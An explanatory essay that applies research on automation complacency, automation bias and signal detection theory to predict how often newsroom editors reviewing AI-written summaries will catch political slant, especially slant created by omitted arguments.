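# Human review as a safeguard against political bias in AI-written text: what research on operators of automated systems predicts

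## Human review of political AI text and the prediction to be tested

Human review, or human-in-the-loop review, means that a person examines a language model's text and can change or stop it before anyone uses it. Publishers, public bodies and lawmakers rely on it as a safeguard against errors and political bias. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* lists it as part of one of three broad approaches that newsrooms take to governing AI. Engineers and psychologists have spent decades studying pilots, control-room operators and air traffic controllers, who have the similar job of watching an automated system and stepping in when it fails. These operators miss faults in repeatable ways. It is less clear whether these findings predict how often a reviewer will catch politically slanted text.

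Suppose a parliament is debating a budget. The government wants to cut housing subsidies and says the cut will hold down borrowing. The opposition says the cut will cost more than it saves, because cities will have to pay for emergency shelter. A newspaper uses a model to draft a short summary of the debate. The draft gives the size of the cut, the government's reason for it, the date of the vote and the fact that the opposition will vote no. Every sentence is true, but the draft leaves out the opposition's argument. An editor who did not follow the debate has a minute to approve it.

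The case is invented, but models do make this kind of error. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five language models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament, and then measured how much of each speech a reader could recover from the summary. Most of the models neglected speakers from the middle of the debate. Most also covered left-of-centre parties more fully than the others, and the gap came mainly from leaving things out, much less from misreporting what people had said. An instruction to give all speakers equal attention did not help. (The models were those of 2025, and newer ones may do better.)

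A one-minute review is also realistic. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) reports that the regional daily Bergens Tidende said its editors spend a minute or two on a model's summary of a news story.

### Who does the checking

At Bergens Tidende, a model summarises a reporter's story, the reporter checks the summary, and then the editor looks at it. Jan Stian Vold, the newspaper's development editor, told Trattner that the check takes a reporter who knows the story between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, while writing a summary by hand takes three to five minutes. He guesses that one in ten summaries needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the summary leaves out what the reporter considers the most important point. Nobody timed any of this, and Trattner discloses that the newspaper helps to fund his research centre.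 The reasoning still holds without the figures, because a reporter knows what should be in the summary and so can notice when it is missing.

An editor who approves text that someone else wrote, or that a model compiled from a debate nobody in the newsroom attended, does not have this advantage. Finding the missing argument takes longer than a minute, because the editor has to go back to the source and work out what a good summary would have contained.

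An auditor samples texts after publication. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish "real-time" oversight, in which a person corrects or halts single outputs, from "systemic" oversight, in which people study accumulated outputs to repair the system. The auditor comes too late to correct the housing summary but can detect patterns that the editor can't. If one summary omits the opposition's argument, the omission may be an accident, but sixty such omissions in a hundred summaries are a pattern. Cunningham and colleagues ran a regression over more than a thousand speeches to find their partisan gap, which nobody could have found by reading a single summary.

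Sometimes only the reader checks AI-written text. Tani (2026) reported in *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries* that the newspaper had quietly given a small subset of visitors a new AI-powered search page. Aarli-Grøndalen (2026) wrote in *New York Times tester KI-sammendrag i søk*, a Norwegian notice on Tani's story, that this was the newsroom's first test of generated text that no journalist or editor checks before publication. Web browsers will also summarise any outlet's article on request. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* that such tools are meant to save people from reading the full article, which leaves them little reason or means to spot a mistake.

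Only the reporter and the editor perform human review in the strict sense, because only they can stop the text from being published. The auditor examines it afterwards, and the reader can only disbelieve it. The prediction is mainly about editors, whose position is the closest to a control-room operator's.

### Slanted and misleading text

Slanted text favours one political side through framing, selection, omission or unequal treatment, even if every sentence is true. Misleading text leads a reader to a false belief through a false, unsupported or wrongly sourced statement. In the budget dispute, a slanted summary might read, "The government will cut housing subsidies to hold down borrowing. The opposition plans to vote against." A misleading one might read, "The opposition accepts that the cut will save money but plans to vote against it." A reader of the slanted version could well form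 a false belief too, that the opposition has no argument, but the text still counts as slanted because no statement in it is false.

Researchers who score political summaries make the same distinction under different names. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) uses separate scales for coverage (how many of the main arguments a summary includes) and faithfulness (the absence of factual errors). *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) divides slant into selection, tone, and shifts in framing that depend on which politician the text is about.

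A reviewer who suspects a statement is false can look it up, but an omitted argument leaves nothing to look up. Even software that can compare a summary with the whole source can misjudge an omission. Cunningham and colleagues invented a debate in which three people argue about spending office money on doughnuts, and scored several summaries with a standard measure of similarity to the source. A summary that dropped one speaker entirely scored 0.71, higher than the 0.62 for a legitimate paraphrase.

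An unslanted summary can also be defined in more than one defensible way. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, measure fairness in multi-source news summaries in several ways, two of which can easily conflict. One is whether each political camp gets an equal share of the summary, and another is whether each camp gets the share it had in the source material. If seven speakers in ten back the government, a summary that gives the government 70% of the space is fair by the second measure but not the first. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, make the general point that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before it makes sense to ask whether people can detect unfairness.

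A reviewer should probably expect little text with slanted wording. Xia and colleagues collected 41,331 summaries of US political news from three browsers and found that 94.7% of ideologically neutral articles received neutral summaries, so about one in twenty picked up a lean. (They also report a figure of 2.6%, probably the average of the leftward and rightward rates.) The summaries more often reduced slant than added it, though unevenly. They made 41.2% of pro-Republican articles more neutral, compared with 22.6% of anti-Republican ones. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Left, Right, or Center?* that nine models drifted towards centrist framing.

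Other measurements are less reassuring. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) defines framing as selective emphasis and omission, and reports that summaries from 27 models often contained more of it than human summaries. Huang and colleagues found that their models gave too little room to centrist perspectives and too much to partisan ones.

Part of the disagreement must come from what each team counts. Xia and colleagues had a model label each article and each summary for framing, tone and evaluative language. The model would probably have labeled the housing summary neutral because its wording is even. Their low percentages are therefore weak evidence about omission, which could be much more common.

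### Hits, misses and false alarms

A reviewer who flags a slanted item scores a hit, and one who approves it commits a miss. Flagging a sound item is a false alarm; approving it is a correct rejection. The catch rate is the number of hits divided by the number of slanted items. Suppose that two reviewers each see the same 100 summaries, of which 10 are slanted. (Ten is a convenient number and matches Vold's guess for summaries that need a fix of any kind.)

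| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A, slanted items | 6 hits | 4 misses | 10 |
| Reviewer A, sound items | 9 false alarms | 81 correct rejections | 90 |
| Reviewer B, slanted items | 3 hits | 7 misses | 10 |
| Reviewer B, sound items | 2 false alarms | 88 correct rejections | 90 |

When faults are rare, a publisher can learn almost nothing about a reviewer's catch rate from overall accuracy. Reviewer B makes the right call on 91 of 100 items and Reviewer A on only 87, yet A catches twice as many slanted summaries. Someone who approved all 100 without reading them would be right 90 times, because only 10 are slanted.

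So which of the two is better at recognising slant? Neither, as it turns out. Signal detection theory, which Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, sets out for general readers, treats every item as producing some amount of evidence in the observer's mind, here a degree of suspicion. Slanted items produce more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how much suspicion the reviewer requires before flagging. If *H* is the hit rate, *F* the false alarm rate, and *z* the function that converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

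*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

For Reviewer A, *H* is 0.60 and *F* is 0.10, which gives a *d′* of about 1.5 and a *c* of about 0.5. For Reviewer B, *H* is 0.30 and *F* is 0.022, which gives the same *d′* of about 1.5 and a *c* of about 1.3. They tell slanted from sound text equally well. B simply wants more suspicion before acting on it. (Psychologists call a low criterion "liberal" and a high one "conservative". They mean nothing political by it, but the words are best avoided here.)

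Changing an editor's criterion and raising *d′* require different remedies. An instruction to be more vigilant can move B's criterion to where A's is, which gives the publisher three more hits but also seven more false alarms. Raising *d′* requires the source document, time to read it, or knowledge of the dispute. An editor who sees only the housing summary and knows nothing of the debate has a *d′* close to zero for the missing argument, and being suspicious won't help. The reporter who sat through the debate is much better able to notice the omission.

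Wixted also writes that researchers still make the mistake of testing people on only one kind of item, which he finds surprisingly common. If an experimenter shows volunteers only slanted articles and counts how many they flag, the experimenter cannot tell whether the volunteers are good at recognizing slant or tend to flag everything.

### The argument and what would count against it

The prediction runs as follows.

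1. People who supervise mostly reliable automation miss a substantial share of its faults.
2. The conditions that cause those misses are present when people review model text.
3. Political slant is no easier to detect than the faults in the supervision studies.

Therefore human review will miss a substantial share of slanted text.

"Substantial" is vague, and no threshold is obviously right. Most publishers would care about a miss rate of one in five, but few would care about one in fifty.

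Most of the support for Premise 1 comes from experiments on automation complacency (checking a system less than its fault rate warrants) and automation bias (using a machine's output instead of weighing the evidence oneself). Lisanne Bainbridge made an older argument from principle in 1983. She observed that organisations install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working, which she called "an impossible task". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, quotes this argument in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

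That seems too strong as a general claim, since people often catch machine errors. Premise 1 would be doubtful if a body of studies showed that trained people, doing their real jobs, caught nearly all of a reliable system's faults without flagging much that was sound. It would also be doubtful if only laboratory volunteers with nothing at stake missed the faults.

The conditions in premise 2 are roughly that the machine is usually right, the supervisor has other work, and there is little time. An editor with a minute per summary and a model that rarely makes obvious mistakes seems to meet all three. A reporter checking a summary of their own story meets them only partly, if at all, because someone who already knows the story can check the summary quickly. The premise is therefore weaker in that case.

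It would also weaken if reviewers distrusted the machine. *Believing or doubting*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, describes people who go on mistrusting an algorithm even after they have seen it outperform humans on average. Such distrust certainly exists in newsrooms. Aarli-Grøndalen reports that Jim Luttrell, who heads the union at the New York Times, said AI summaries had made embarrassing mistakes every time anyone introduced them. An editor who believes that won't approve drafts without checking them. But distrust by itself only lowers the criterion, so the editor flags more drafts, sound and faulty alike. A record of what editors do would be better evidence. If most of them open the source before approving a draft, and still do so after months of clean drafts, premise 2 is wrong about them.

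Premise 3 is the most open to doubt, and it could fail in either direction. People can agree on whether a gauge is outside its limits, but they can't settle whether a text is slanted until someone picks a standard. When the slant lies in an omission, the reviewer also has nothing to react to. Even for Pastorino and Moosavi's 320 expert-labelled examples, agreement reached only 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that slant may be harder to detect than the faults in the supervision studies, in which case the conclusion follows more easily.

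An experiment that EDPS describes is closer to reviewing text for political slant than monitoring a gauge is. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, and gave some of them recommendations from one of two versions of an AI system, only one of which was built to reduce bias. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. At face value, this suggests a sensitivity near zero. But they also tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, so some of them may have noticed the unfairness and gone along with it.

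Some slant, however, is easy to see. Most readers notice loaded adjectives, and a committed partisan may notice every slight against their own party and also see some that aren't there. To test premise 3, an experimenter would mix slanted and sound summaries, give reviewers about a minute for each, and report false alarms along with hits. A *d′* clearly above what operators achieve with ordinary machine faults would refute the premise. It might refute it only for loaded wording and not for omission, in which case the prediction would apply only to cases like the housing summary, where nothing on the page is wrong.

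## Automation complacency: why supervisors check less

Automation complacency makes supervisors miss a reliable machine's faults because they have stopped looking for them. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments and identified three features that most definitions share: a person is responsible for monitoring an automated system, the person checks it less often than some standard or optimal rate, and this visibly harms the performance of the whole system, usually because the person misses a malfunction or reacts to it late.

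Even an overworked and worried editor can be complacent in this sense, because the definition doesn't concern attitude. Suppose the editor in the housing example approves the summary without opening the record of the debate, and the newspaper prints it with the opposition's argument missing. We can call this complacency only if we know how often an editor *should* open the record, and there is no agreed figure. Critics have emphasized a similar gap in the experiments.

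### Bainbridge's ironies

Concern about how well people supervise automation predates the experiments. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) described a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to replace them. The designer automates whatever can be automated, which leaves the operator mostly to watch for failures and take over when one happens. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at watching for failures, and that a job spent watching also makes them worse at taking over.

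"Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, cites vigilance studies from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Bainbridge added that operators won't monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. A classic remedy was to make operators log the readings, but she noted that people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". An editor can likewise tick a box beside each draft without noticing what the draft says.

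Operators also lose the skills they need to take over. Manual skills fade without use, and people retrieve knowledge less easily when they seldom need it. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people about to run a process by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone who has only been watching lacks that feel and has to act when something has already gone wrong. She also feared that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The same could happen in newsrooms, where an editor who has only approved debate summaries, and never written them, may not know what belongs in one.

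Some experimental evidence supports this. Wickens and Kessel found that people detected a system's failures better when they controlled it by hand than when they monitored automation. Strauch, who used to work for the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites their work in a 2017 tribute also called *Ironies of Automation*. He considers the problems Bainbridge described still unsolved.

When Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in "Ironies of Automation" that the human monitor has "an impossible task", she was writing about computers that make decisions because human judgement is not good enough, which is a narrower claim than people who quote her tend to suppose. A person who could not have made the decision can't tell whether the computer made it well, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Newspapers use language models to save time, not because editors are incapable of summarising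 a debate. An editor can therefore check a summary properly, but doing so is slow and uses up the time that the newspaper wanted to save.

Supervisors do not always rely on the machine. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. Some editors would presumably rather rewrite every AI draft than approve it.

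### The experiments

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), published a decade after Bainbridge's paper, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency made people miss faults. Forty people took part, using a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, each participant had to keep a drifting marker on target, keep fuel tanks at the right level and watch a set of engine gauges, all at the same time. An automated routine handled the gauges and corrected most malfunctions. When it missed one, the participant was supposed to notice and step in.

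For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the others, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. Each person did four half-hour sessions. Participants with the constant routine detected 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the variable routine detected 82%. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

In the other experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the routine's reliability changed. This result is useful for anyone designing a review process because it shows that people could read the gauges well enough to spot failures. The participants with three jobs missed failures because their attention had gone to the two jobs that weren't automated.

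A light workload may also explain why an earlier study found no complacency. In 1989 Thackray and Touchstone, researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration, gave people a simulated air traffic control task, with or without an automated aid that pointed out conflicts between aircraft. The aid failed twice in a two-hour session, but the people who had it still detected the conflicts about as well as those who worked without it. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that the participants had too little else to do to become complacent. Their own experiments support this, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

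The failures in the 1993 experiments were not even rare. The better routine let through one malfunction in eight, which is close to the one summary in ten that Jan Stian Vold of Bergens Tidende guesses needs a fix. Molloy and Parasuraman followed up in 1996 with a routine that failed just once in half an hour. Only about half of the people doing all three jobs noticed, and they did worse when the failure came late in the session. (Why rarity itself makes faults harder to catch is a separate problem.)

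*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk at NASA by Wickens (2021), describes a similar effect with a simulated robotic arm. Some participants steered the arm by hand, others followed a guidance line on the screen, and others supervised an autopilot that followed the line. They practised for several hours with automation that made no mistakes, then did six more trials in which it was correct. On the seventh trial, the coordinates were wrong and led the arm into a table. The autopilot group did best while the automation worked and worst when it failed. The guidance-line group got some of the benefit, and its performance suffered little when the automation failed.

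The lumberjack in Wickens's title stands for the idea that more automation makes failures harder to handle, just as a taller tree falls harder. Having a model write the whole summary is more convenient, but if the pattern holds for text, it will leave the editor less prepared for a fault than having the model list the speakers and mark the main passages for the editor to write up.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experienced people as well as novices, including pilots who did the same kind of simulated tasks. Metzger and Parasuraman reported in 2005 that an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft helped experienced air traffic controllers while it was reliable. When it missed a conflict, the controllers were less likely to notice it than when they worked without any aid. Wickens describes experiments in Singapore with 48 people who had air traffic control experience, in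 which an aid that had always been right recommended a course into other traffic. Success rates dropped at that first failure, but much less among those who could see the danger on a display of the aircraft's altitudes.

Practice does not seem to help much either. Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman (2001) had some people practise the simulation by hand for 30 minutes and others for an hour before the automation took over. Those who practised longer were no better at catching its failures. This counts against the idea that a short training course for reviewers will solve the problem, though years of relevant experience might still help.

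### Two accidents

An experiment with a simulated engine can't show whether people would be as careless with a real ship. On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard when it ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the GPS receiver had lost its signal about an hour after the ship left port the day before. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. It displayed two small abbreviations to indicate the change, but nobody noticed them for more than 30 hours.

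The officers did check the ship's position, plotting it on a paper chart every hour as the master had told them to. But they took the positions from the GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with the autopilot's map. A second receiver on the bridge, which used radio stations on land, showed the correct position when the ship grounded, but the second officer regarded it as a backup and did not consult it. An alarm also compared the GPS position with the autopilot's own estimate, but by then both came from the same compass and speed readings, so it did not sound.

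Warnings from outside the system did not help. On the last evening, lookouts reported lights that should not have been there, and the second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. When the master asked about a particular buoy, he said he had seen it, although he had not. The NTSB concluded that after three and a half years of reliable GPS, the officers may have come to believe they no longer needed a second source of position information. It named their overreliance on automation as a cause of the grounding, along with inadequate training, poor equipment design and the second officer's inaction.

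An editor who carefully rereads a draft summary without opening the record of the debate is doing something very like those hourly plots. The draft will seem consistent, because the editor is comparing it only with itself.

In the second accident, the supervisor was hardly checking. On 18 March 2018, a test car fitted with Uber's own automated driving system killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that she had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. She looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond.

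Uber had made the operator's distraction more likely. About five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely looked at the videos. Uber's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, so operators had good reason to expect an uneventful trip. The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and also blamed Uber for not guarding against it.

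Accident reports cannot show how often supervisors catch errors, because nobody investigates the voyages on which an officer spots a bad reading and corrects it. They do make it harder to dismiss the experimental results as the behavior of bored volunteers with nothing at stake. But the Tempe crash is a rather doubtful example of complacency. Watching a video while supervising a car breaks the rules, and boredom would explain it about as well as complacency.

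### Is complacency an explanation?

Some researchers think the concept of complacency should be abandoned. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour into things that can be measured, that it cannot be falsified, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to describe. Dekker renewed the criticism in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, using Parasuraman and Manzey's model as an example and recalling an old warning that such models are circular. It is easy to say that an officer missed a fault because he was complacent when the only evidence of his complacency is that he missed the fault.

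This criticism seems right about accident investigations. After a ship runs aground, an investigator can call almost any lapse complacent. The criticism works less well against the experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues compared groups, counted how many failures each group caught, and specified conditions under which the misses should disappear. Such experiments can fail to find complacency, as Thackray and Touchstone's did.

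*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a simple simulated neural network that reproduces the main findings without assuming a mysterious state of mind. These include the basic complacency effect, the benefit of varying reliability, and the influence of task complexity. The model explains results that were already known, which is easier than predicting new ones, but it does provide a mechanism rather than just a label. In a way, it also fits what Dekker and Hollnagel wanted, which was for researchers to talk less about inferred mental states and more about what people do.

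For political text, the most important criticism is that the concept of complacency has been stretched too far. Studies of people monitoring gauges and radar screens provide only limited evidence about editors, and calling an editor complacent doesn't add to it.

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, objected that a missed fault alone does not show that an operator checked too little. A person with several jobs can't look at everything all the time, and should look least often at whatever seldom goes wrong, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some faults. Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor design may be at fault (quoted in *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance). In *The ironies of human factors* (2025), Hollnagel and Dekker likewise complain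 that their field treats variation in human performance as a liability, when systems could not work without it.

The housing summary can show how Moray's argument applies to an editor. Let *t* be the time it takes to check a draft against the record, *p* the share of drafts that are slanted, *q* the chance that a check catches the slant, and *L* the harm from publishing a slanted summary, expressed as the amount of an editor's time that it would be worth spending to prevent it. Checking is worthwhile when

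*p* × *q* × *L* > *t*

Suppose an editor takes 15 minutes to check a draft summary against the record, and catches 60% of slanted drafts. If one draft in ten is slanted, checking is worthwhile as long as preventing a slanted summary is worth more than about four hours of the editor's time. If the model improves and only one draft in a hundred is slanted, the threshold rises to about 42 hours. An editor who then stops opening the record may be lazy, or may have correctly judged that checking is no longer worth the time.

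The editor loses the 15 minutes spent checking, but most of the harm from a missed omission falls on readers and on the party whose argument was left out. Skipping the check may therefore be sensible for an editor with a deadline but a bad policy for the newspaper.

A few researchers have tried to compare how much people check with how much they should. Bagheri and Jamieson's *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, and applies the result to data from an earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation used their attention less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time, which would be surprising if growing complacency caused their misses. By contrast, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people checked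 too little by a standard fixed in advance. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed its faults, and they typically looked at only some of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis. This standard is demanding, though, because it ignores the time and effort that checking takes.

So it remains unsettled how much of what supervisors miss is due to their own failure and how much to a reasonable response to having too much to do. The answer hardly affects the predicted catch rate, because the newspaper publishes the slanted summary either way, but it matters a lot for the remedy. Telling editors to be more careful might work if they have grown careless. If they have sensibly decided that checking takes too much effort, the newspaper has to make it easier, for instance by putting the relevant speeches next to the draft, or give them less other work.

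### From gauges to drafts

An operator watching gauges can miss an engine malfunction while looking at the fuel tanks, but an editor will at least see every draft, because each one stays on the screen until somebody approves it. A busy editor skips checking the source, and perhaps thinking seriously about what the draft leaves out.

It helps to split the catch rate in two. If an editor properly checks only some drafts, and catches nothing in the others, then

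catch rate = share of drafts properly checked × catch rate within those checks

People with nothing else to do caught nearly every engine-gauge fault, so the chance of spotting a fault when checking the gauges was close to 1. The 33% detection rate in the main experiment must therefore have come mostly from people not checking the gauges, or glancing at them without taking them in. This explains why removing the other tasks made such a difference.

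Loaded wording may be similar. Suppose an attentive reviewer catches 95% of drafts that contain an openly insulting adjective, but with a full queue properly checks only one draft in three. The reviewer would then catch about 32% of those drafts when busy and 95% with no other work to do. These numbers are invented, but a publisher in this position would have a workload problem and could fix it by hiring more reviewers.

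Catch rates could be very different for omissions. If an attentive reviewer with the record open finds only 30% of missing arguments, a busy one will find 10%. Clearing the queue would then triple the catch rate, but seven out of ten slanted summaries would still get through.

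## Automation bias: why people accept a machine's wrong advice

A person with automation bias may follow the machine even with the evidence in view, whereas a complacent editor doesn't look at the evidence. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, describes two kinds of error that result from automation bias. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong advice without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

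Suppose the newspaper with the housing summary gives its editors a second tool, which highlights possible slant in each draft. If the tool highlights nothing and an editor therefore approves a draft without noticing that the opposition's argument is missing, the editor has made an omission error. A commission error would be keeping the draft's description of the opposition's position as "an unfunded promise" when the record of the debate, open in the next window, shows that the opposition's spokesman explained how to pay for the subsidies.

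Editors can make both errors without the second tool, because the draft is a kind of advice about what mattered in the debate. An editor who treats it as advice will take a missing argument as a sign that nobody made it.

### Skitka's simulated flights

A miss counts as an omission error only if the person would have caught the problem without the machine. Skitka therefore tested people with and without an automated aid on the same events. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

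The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions about another six. Skitka had warned the students that the aid could make mistakes and told them the gauges and the map were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary events handled correctly, of 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Unannounced events missed, of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
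| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | (none given) |
| All events handled correctly, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Any button press counted as noticing an event, even the wrong one. Students followed the aid's wrong instructions about two times in three, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

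The aid still improved people's scores overall. With it, they got about 11 more ordinary events right, but about 6 more wrong among the 12 on which it failed. If they had kept responding to it in the same way, it would have stopped improving their scores once it was wrong about one event in five. So a newspaper could find that its editors produce better summaries overall with a model's drafts, and still publish more slanted ones.

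On average, the students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, and this feeling predicted errors better than their estimates of the aid's accuracy did. An editor who tells a survey that AI summaries are unreliable may therefore still approve a bad one.

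The participants were students earning course credit, and no lives depended on their flights. But the experiment is at least a partial answer to Moray's objection to the complacency studies. The unaided students had the same joystick, map and gauges to handle, and they caught nearly all of the six events, so a heavy workload can't explain the difference by itself.

### Three routes to a commission error

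Skitka's gauges were always on the screen, so there was no record of who had looked at them before following a wrong instruction. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, hid each reading until the participant clicked on it, so the clicks showed which readings had been checked. They used the same kind of simulated life-support system as Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, and participants could check the aid's diagnosis before ordering a repair.

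An automated diagnostic aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 engineering students who had the aid ordered the wrong repair, while 13 of the 14 who worked without it got the diagnosis right.

Only seven of those 18 students hadn't checked the aid's advice. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and the readings plainly contradicted the aid. Students who caught the error slowed down when they reached readings that didn't fit, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

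In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation straight after the decision and asked people what they had seen. Eleven had followed a wrong diagnosis, and they had reached it by three routes:

- Six had not checked all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened all the readings but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which is what the aid's diagnosis implied. The actual flow was much lower.
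- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, without being able to give a clear reason.

Eleven people are too few to show how common each route is, but the second is a problem for anyone who wants to audit human review. An editor might open the record of the housing debate, scroll through the opposition's speech, and still believe the draft's claim that the speech offered no way to pay for the subsidies. A newspaper that logs whether editors open the source would count this as a completed check.

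A reviewer who reads the record of a debate should be even more likely to miss an omission from its summary, because nothing in the record contradicts a summary that leaves something out. The nitrogen reading, by comparison, directly contradicted the aid.

Students who had seen the aid fail were less likely to follow its wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 who had seen it fail once before did so, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it make a mistake. Experience should help newsroom editors too, since an editor who fixes one draft in ten sees failures often. But if most of those fixes are for clumsy grammar, the editor may mainly learn to look for that rather than political bias.

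These experiments don't provide a usable rate for editors. In the first, 43% of the students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 12.5% in the second. Manzey and colleagues report figures of 21% and 75% from two earlier studies.

### When it is reasonable to defer

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak from strong automation bias. A person with weak automation bias follows the machine without consulting contrary evidence that is within easy reach. A person with strong automation bias attends to that evidence and follows the machine anyway. The first is close to complacency, and they regard it as negligence when the stakes are high. They attribute the second to excessive trust. (Someone who looks at a reading without taking it in doesn't fit well in either category.)

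An experiment with 28 pathology experts has been cited as an example of strong automation bias. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and could revise their estimates after seeing an AI system's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that they made 560 estimates with the AI's help, and in 67 of them they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38. The paper gives an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 out of 560). But the 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the experts must have accepted a higher share of its *wrong* advice. Time pressure did not make them switch to wrong answers more often, but it seems to have made the resulting errors larger.

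Were these experts biased, though? A person who isn't sure of an answer and defers to a system that is usually right may be behaving sensibly. Suppose a model and an editor each answer a yes-or-no question about a debate. The model is right 90% of the time, the editor is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the model is right is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

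and the editor should defer. If the editor has just read the relevant speech and is 99% reliable about what it said, the probability falls to about 0.08, and deferring would be foolish. Skitka's gauges were always right, so a student who had read them had no reason at all to follow the aid. Few editors have a source that settles whether a summary is *fair*, even if the record settles who said what.

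Jovchevski and colleagues reply to this objection that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system can do, however unsure the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who thinks that an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is creditworthy. The officer knows that the data behind an AI scoring system included too few such applicants, but accepts its high-risk rating anyway because the system has generally worked well. General reliability is a poor reason to defer in a case where the system has a known weakness.

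That seems right, and an editor who knows that models tend to neglect speakers from the middle of a debate is in much the same position as the loan officer. The reply is less convincing when the person doesn't know where the system is weak. A pathologist who gives up a right answer has made a mistake, but one mistake doesn't show that it was unreasonable to trust the system.

It is also uncertain whether people follow a machine's advice more readily than a human's. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others, in which people decided whether to cooperate with a stranger in a money game. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a supposed human expert had no significant effect. An earlier experiment on doctors,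 by Gaube and others, suggests that the AI label makes no such difference. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), humans wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate under either label.

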